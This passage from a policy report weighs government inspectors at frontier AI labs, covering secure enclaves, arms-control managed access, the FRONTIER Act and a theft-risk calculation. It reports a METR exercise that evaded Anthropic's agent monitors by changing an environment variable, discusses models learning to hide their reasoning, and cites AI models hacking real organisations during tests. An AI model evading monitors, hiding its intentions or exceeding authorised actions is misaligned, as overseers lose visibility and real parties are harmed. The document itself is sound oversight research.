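2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented machine. This gives them no special power except the ability to switch it off.
3. The enclave produces hashes of all the software it is running and signs them with a secret key that belongs to the chip. The chip maker publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.
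4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, the lab sends in the weights and the inspector sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The program runs and releases the result. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the keys to its memory.

The code that runs a model can itself be secret, because it reveals something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding numbers. None of those operations can send data out of the enclave, so the other side doesn't need to read the hidden code to know that it can't leak anything.

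An enclave is the only one of these safeguards that hides both the weights from the inspector and the inspector's questions from the lab. This protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, or if someone extracts the chip's secret key. An enclave also can't replace reading documents or talking to staff.

### Two trials

In 2024, staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, tried the method with harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of both, and each side reviewed and approved the code before it ran.

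The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all of the time agreeing on what to run. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a lab would not accept for its real models.

In August 2026 Google announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model from 2025. One set of questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI tests. No model had processed these questions before. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in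 Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial is evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe.

The protection was also weaker than it should have been in theory. Google could not replace all of its proprietary code in time, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. An enclave is meant to protect people from a cloud company that might cheat, but Google supplied the cloud, owned the model being tested and ran the service that checked the enclave's signature. A government inspector should insist on a cloud that the lab doesn't control.

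Size is another obstacle. The trial used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. An outsider might learn something about a model's design from the timing of messages between the chips. Encryption slows the chips by less than 5 percent, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck. A statute with standard terms could remove much of the legal work. Technical standards may come from NIST, which has an agreement with OpenMined to work on evaluations of this kind.

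### What arms inspectors let a site hide

Arms control treaties deal with the same problem through managed access, which lets a site hide some things from inspectors as long as it still proves what the treaty requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules. A government that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection". The inspected country must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours. The OPCW, the organisation that carries out the inspections, publishes the treaty text, which lets the inspected country:

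- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present
- ask inspectors to pick a certain number or percentage of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to offer another way to settle the question, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation.

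The inspectors must also use the least intrusive methods that will do the job, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. In their report, they must assess how much access they got and how far it allowed them to do their work. The inspected country sees a draft and can ask for confidential details to be removed, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to remove them.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. Countries can also apply them to routine inspections of some commercial chemical plants.

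The nuclear equivalent, the Model Additional Protocol, also dates from 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The IAEA's member states responded with the protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples. The European version, the *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement*, also requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

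Under the model protocol, a country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to stop weapons knowledge from spreading, or to meet safety and security requirements. But managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Environmental sampling helps nuclear inspectors detect violations without learning a plant's secrets. An inspector wipes a cloth over surfaces in a uranium enrichment plant, and a laboratory analyses the dust. The particles can show that the plant enriched uranium beyond its declared level, but they reveal almost nothing about how its centrifuges work. AI has few similar tests. The closest may be measuring how much computing power a lab has used, which could expose an undeclared training run without revealing how the model was trained.

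The United States accepted the protocol on easier terms. Its version covers only civilian facilities, excludes activities with direct national security significance, and lets the United States decide when and where managed access applies (NTI, 2021). This does little harm, because everyone already knows the country has nuclear weapons. AI labs would probably like similar terms, but an inspector can't rule out a hidden danger if the lab decides what the inspection covers and doesn't have to prove anything in return.

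### The lab can watch the inspector

In Hurel and colleagues' list of controls, the developer alone is responsible for every technical measure. It also decides what an evaluator needs to know and reviews the pattern of their queries. This makes sense for a private evaluator, who is there at the lab's invitation. But a government inspector may be looking for something the lab would prefer to hide, and the lab could see from the logs where the inspector was looking.

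If a lab saw an inspector open the records of an incident, it could prepare its explanation before the first interview. If the inspector opened an obscure file the morning after talking to an engineer, the lab could guess who had mentioned it. The lab could also limit what the inspector sees without refusing outright, by approving requests slowly or deciding that a file is outside the inspector's role. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of giving outsiders access to private AI systems are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' privacy.

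The lab still has a good reason to log inspectors' activity. Monitoring software on a work computer caught the FDA chemist who traded on drug approvals, and a lab without logs could not spot similar abuse. Giving inspectors government laptops would keep their work private from the lab but would move the lab's secrets onto government machines.

It would be better to keep the logs away from people who might misuse them. The lab's security team could receive automatic alerts about copying, unusually large downloads or logins from unfamiliar locations. The full record of what the inspector read would go, encrypted, to an independent custodian such as the agency's inspector general, who would open it only if the lab gave a good reason.

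The inspected party should not hold the inspection recordings. In February 2021 Iran cut back the IAEA's access but let the agency's cameras keep recording, on the condition that Iran held the recordings until the United States lifted sanctions. The sanctions stayed in place, and in June 2022 Iran had the cameras removed. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges.

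The law could also limit how a lab uses what it learns from watching inspectors. The patent order lets the owner of the source code watch the other side's reviewers, but only to make sure that they don't record, copy or transmit it. An AI law could include the same limit and penalise a lab that used its logs to identify an employee who had talked to an inspector. Inspectors can also protect themselves a little by asking for more files than they need and choosing some at random.

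### Two formulas in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, contains two rules on how far a company may restrict the people checking it. Neither covers government inspectors, but Congress could use either as a template.

The looser rule applies to the auditors who would check each year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could require auditors to review documents on its premises and restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The clause doesn't explicitly require the restrictions to be reasonable. The audit report would have to describe the information the auditors reviewed, but not what the developer had kept from them.

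The stricter rule would apply to the licensed verifiers who would assess the largest developers continuously. They would get unredacted material on request, and the developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Verifiers would have to report any material limit on their access, much as chemical weapons inspectors must report how much access they got.

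The verifiers' rule is better for embedded inspectors. A ban on notes might be tolerable for an auditor who visits once a year, but an inspector who has to reconstruct six months of work from memory will make mistakes. A narrower restriction would let inspectors take notes freely but require them to keep the notes at the lab, locked up by the agency. The lab could then check only the pages that leave the building, and only for agreed categories of secrets.

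The access clause doesn't say who decides whether a restriction is narrow enough, so a developer could impose one that is too broad and argue about it later. Verifiers would have a strong reason to object, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. The exception is for a verifier that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Under the bill's wording, reporting that the developer's restrictions got in the way would not be enough.

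### An example: checking a claim about a training run

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs check this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Suppose a lab says no reward in its latest training run depended on the written reasoning. The run used 400 graders, programs that score the model's work on different tasks, and an inspector has to find out whether any of them read the reasoning.

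| Design | What the inspector does | What the inspector learns | What stays protected | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Reads the code of all 400 graders on a lab computer | The lab's whole grading method | The files, but not the ideas in them | Little, given enough time |
| Managed access | Sees a list of what each grader reads, and the full code of 40 chosen at random | The details of 40 graders | The code of the other 360 | A few false entries in the list |
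| Enclave | Runs an agreed program over all 400 graders | Whether any grader breaks the rule, and how many do | All of the code | Anything the program doesn't search for |

The reading room is the best design for noticing the unexpected. For example, a person could spot that a grader passes the reasoning to another AI model instead of reading it directly, which a simple program would miss. Reviewing all the graders at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, and by the end the inspector would know a great deal that a rival lab would pay for.

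Managed access is good at catching widespread cheating but bad at catching a single mistake. If 20 of the 400 graders break the rule, inspectors who pick 40 at random have about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one breaks it, the chance is 10 percent.

The enclave reveals the least. It may also be easier to build than the one in Google's trial, since searching 400 programs takes far less computing power than running a large AI model. The hard part would be writing a search that catches indirect routes like the one through a second model.

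All three designs depend on the lab supplying the right files. It could instead show the inspector clean graders that it never used. To prevent this, the lab could send the agency a hash of each grader when the run starts and a hash of the run's logs every day. The inspector could then check that the files match the hashes and that the logs show the run used those graders. Someone has to set this up before training begins, which is a strong argument for having an inspector at the lab instead of sending one after a problem.

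The inspector should probably combine the designs. They could run the enclave program over all 400 graders, then study any it flagged, plus ten more chosen at random, in the reading room. If the program flagged none, the inspector would leave knowing the details of ten graders instead of 400. They should also ask the engineers whether anybody had raised concerns about the grading, which may be the quickest way to find a problem that nobody wrote a program to detect.

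## Do inspectors make a lab more or less secure on balance?

Nobody has measured this, so any answer must combine evidence from other industries with guesses about how often people steal. Inspectors would probably make a poorly protected lab safer, as long as their job includes checking the lab's defences against theft and its secrets stay off government computers. At a lab that already guards its secrets well, they could easily make security worse overall, especially if they can reach the model weights.

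### How inspectors could improve security

An inspector can check whether the controls a lab describes work. The best example so far comes from a private evaluator. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said the flaw was hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester of the finished model would have had little chance of finding it. A dishonest employee might have found it, and could perhaps have used it to make an AI agent collect files unnoticed.

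Reviewers who see only a company's paperwork cannot run this kind of test. In October, on METR's behalf, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight.

Inspectors would also make it harder for a lab to hide a breach. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff and board about a 2023 break-in to its messaging system, but not the public or the FBI. After hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers in 2016, the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating Uber's security. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022.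 An inspector who reads the security team's alerts every day would be much harder to fool than a regulator who asks questions by letter and depends on honest answers.

Even an honest company can find problems it had missed by preparing its records for an outsider. In July Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

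The government could also use inspectors to pass on threat intelligence, such as a warning that a foreign service is targeting a particular team. Some of the 17 people interviewed for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), said that the information the government already shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with a confusing number of agencies. An inspector who knew a lab's systems could pick out the warnings that mattered to it.

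This benefit may be shrinking as labs hire former intelligence officers themselves. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes other such recruitment. But a former intelligence officer employed by one lab does not know what happened at a rival last week. An agency with inspectors at several labs could see how a thief targeted one lab and warn the others the same day.

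Finally, inspectors give employees someone to tell about security problems. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may mention things to on-site reviewers that they have not raised with management. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak protection against foreign espionage, and that the memo was a reason for his later dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. An inspector could have looked into the weaknesses he described without deciding why he was dismissed.

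How much of this a lab would get depends on what the inspectors are there to do. Under most proposals, they would look for dangerous models rather than thieves. Charnock and colleagues recommend that inspectors at least examine how a lab monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. They leave the protection of weights for later. The four organisations that OpenAI let in this autumn are also studying how models behave. Some of this work helps against thieves, because an AI agent with broad access is a kind of insider. But an inspector who spends the day reading a model's answers would notice a security lapse only by chance, and would still be one more person with access.

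### Evidence from other industries

Mitch and colleagues reviewed seven American systems for enforcing security rules. These cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear plants, health records, payment cards, and two overlapping groups of defence contractors. They also discuss an eighth, which approves cloud companies for federal use.

The clearest finding is that companies often have weaker security than they claim. In the early years of the federal health privacy law, the health department mostly relied on hospitals, insurers and other organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found some that did not use multifactor login, were slow to deal with software flaws and protected sensitive information poorly.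 Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

AI labs are in roughly the position those contractors were in before 2019. Their published security standards are mostly self-descriptions, though the labs hire outside firms for some tests.

Inspection does not always work, however. At one point, the health department was down to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. Some tools used to scan companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants found it irrelevant. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can encourage companies to tick boxes and assume they are secure.

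An AI inspectorate would watch only a handful of companies, so it could avoid the health department's problem. Outdated guidance is a more likely failure, because labs change their systems constantly and CAISSI already struggles to keep skilled staff.

The chemical programme also shows how inspection can create a new target. Plants sent the government their security plans and assessments of their own weak points through an online portal. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, which ended the inspections, but the files remained, so the plants still carried the risk after they had stopped benefiting from inspection. In January 2024 hackers broke into the portal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned companies that the hackers might have seen their plans.

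None of this measures whether inspection reduces theft. Mitch and colleagues could not say which system produces the best security because there is too little public data on how well companies perform under each one. An audit that finds missing safeguards shows only that there was something to fix. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closer to a direct test by staging mock attacks on power plants, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that government hackers could do something similar at AI labs.

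The best measurement of inspections comes from workplace safety. In a 2012 paper in Science, the economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it had not chosen. They found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. These results may not carry over to espionage, because spies, unlike workplace hazards, will try another route when one is closed.

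### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how large the benefit of inspection would have to be. All of its inputs are guesses.

Suppose 2,000 people at a lab can reach valuable algorithmic secrets, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing some in a given year. The lab should then expect 0.2 thefts a year, or one every five years. Ten inspectors who are as honest as the staff would add 0.001 thefts a year, an increase of 0.5 percent. If foreign intelligence services targeted inspectors so heavily that each was ten times as likely to steal as a staff member, the ten inspectors would add 0.01 thefts a year, an increase of 5 percent.

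The inspectors' agency also keeps their findings. If those files contain algorithmic secrets and hackers have a 2 percent chance each year of breaking into them, that adds 0.02 expected thefts a year, or 10 percent of the lab's existing risk. This is twice the risk from the ten heavily targeted inspectors. The files and the inspectors together add 0.03 expected thefts a year, so the inspectors would have to cut the lab's existing risk by 15 percent to offset the increase.

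That is a realistic target. A lab could reach it by cutting the number of people with access from 2,000 to 1,700, which a good inspector might persuade it to do. But that would prevent one theft every 33 years on average, so nobody could tell from a lab's own record whether the inspectors were worth having.

The same calculation works for other assumptions. It multiplies the number of inspectors by each one's chance of stealing, adds the chance of a breach at the agency, and divides the total by the expected thefts without inspectors. Each table row after the second changes one assumption from the second row.

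| Assumption | Thefts a year without inspectors | Added by inspectors | Added by agency's files | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors as honest as staff | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.5% |
| Inspectors ten times as likely to steal | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 15% |
| Agency keeps no algorithmic secrets | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 5% |
| Twenty inspectors | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Agency has a 10% yearly chance of breach | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 55% |
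| Only 500 people at the lab have access | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Staff and inspectors both ten times likelier to steal | 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Staff and inspectors both ten times less likely to steal | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 105% |

The result depends most on how often the lab already loses secrets and how likely hackers are to break into the agency. Doubling the number of inspectors raises the required cut only from 15 to 20 percent, but a 10 percent chance of a breach at the agency raises it to 55 percent. In the last row, the extra risk is too large to offset even if inspectors stopped every theft by the lab's staff.

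The inspectors' honesty affects a lab's security less than critics might expect. Roughly one bank examiner is prosecuted for every 17,000 examiner-years, which is not far from the model's rate of 1 in 10,000 for ordinary staff, although both figures could be far too low.

Weights are different because, as RAND points out, a lab can keep them on secured central servers. Suppose only 50 people can reach the weights, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a year. The lab would expect 0.005 thefts a year, or one every 200 years. Ten inspectors with equal access would raise the risk by 20 percent if they were as likely to steal as staff. If they were ten times as likely, the risk would triple, and even eliminating the risk from staff would not offset the increase.

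The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Hackers can attack the lab too. If they would steal its algorithmic secrets 0.1 times a year, the starting risk rises to 0.3, and the inspectors need to cut it by only 10 percent.
- An inspector's file may be worth less than the code an employee could copy. If it were worth a quarter as much, the agency's files would add 2.5 percent instead of 10. But a file that listed unfixed flaws could help a thief steal everything else.
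- One breach at the agency could expose every lab it inspects at the same time, so losses across the industry would come together.
- Inspectors may find the worst weaknesses in their first year, while the added risk continues for as long as they stay. The benefit lasts only if labs would otherwise let their controls slip again.

The California study gives one possible benchmark, since inspections there cut injuries by 9.4 percent. If inspections cut thefts by the same percentage, the reduction would exceed the 5 percent needed when the agency does not hold algorithmic secrets but fall short of the 15 percent needed when it does.

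### The case for each side

People who think inspectors would help security can point out that thousands of employees, contractors and cloud staff can already reach some of a lab's secrets, and that the known thefts came from people like them. Ten vetted officials barred from joining a rival for a year or two would add very little to that risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators could in some respects be less likely than employees to carry secrets to competitors, because employees may be able to move directly to one. Labs also have a weak incentive to protect the public, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. An inspector with no stake in the release date might insist on a security fix that a busy manager would postpone.

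The strongest reply is that, even if most of this is true, a lab can get the security benefits without a resident inspector. Government hackers could spend two weeks attacking a lab's defences, report to its security team and leave. A law could require labs to report serious breaches within 72 hours, as in the strictest system that Mitch and colleagues outline. Neither measure requires an official to learn how the lab trains its models. Hosting inspectors also takes up time that a lab's engineers, lawyers and security staff could spend fixing known problems. Government testers can also cause harm. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

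This reply is persuasive if security is the only reason for having inspectors. But most proposals would put them there to watch for dangerous models, and if they will be there anyway, they should be compared with other ways of doing the same job. Remote testers often need credentials that work over the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that attackers commonly break into organisations with stolen credentials, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Moving those testers onto company laptops in the lab's offices could make the lab safer. A two-week mock attack would also be unlikely to reveal that the company had hidden a breach the month before.

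### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about what inspectors could reach. An inspector who checks security needs access logs, lists of who can open which files, and the results of past tests. These records are sensitive, but they do not explain how to train a model. Inspectors who see only these records could provide most of the benefit with little of the risk. The risk is higher if they also read training code, and much higher if they can copy weights. If lab staff run the inspectors' tests on the servers that hold the weights, the number of people with access to the weights stays at 50.

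The two sides also tend to assume different things about where the findings go. Supporters often picture something like METR's team at Anthropic, which uses the company's equipment, while critics picture an agency like the OCC, where hackers read officials' email for almost two years. In the model, moving from an arrangement like the OCC's to one like METR's cuts the required benefit from 15 percent to 5 percent. An agency that kept only its conclusions and left the technical evidence at the lab would get most of that improvement, but it could struggle to prove its case if the lab disputed a finding.

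The two sides disagree most about how weak the labs' security was to begin with, which outsiders can judge only from fragments. An essay in War on the Rocks compares the leading labs' security to Swiss cheese. It cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, written with unusual inside access, which described weaknesses at every stage of model development, including exposure to attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Labs have had more than a year to improve since then, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this year's hacking incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that in October an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI led researchers to call for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access.

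If the labs are as weak as this suggests, the rows with high theft rates are closer to the truth, and inspectors who cut thefts by 6 percent would be worth having. But a weak lab would find it harder to notice a dishonest inspector, so it should start with security inspectors and let other inspectors see its training methods later.

The balance could reverse as labs improve. If a lab cut its thefts from one every five years to one every 50, inspectors would have far fewer to prevent. The agency's files would need to be ten times harder to break into to keep their share of the added risk at 10 percent.
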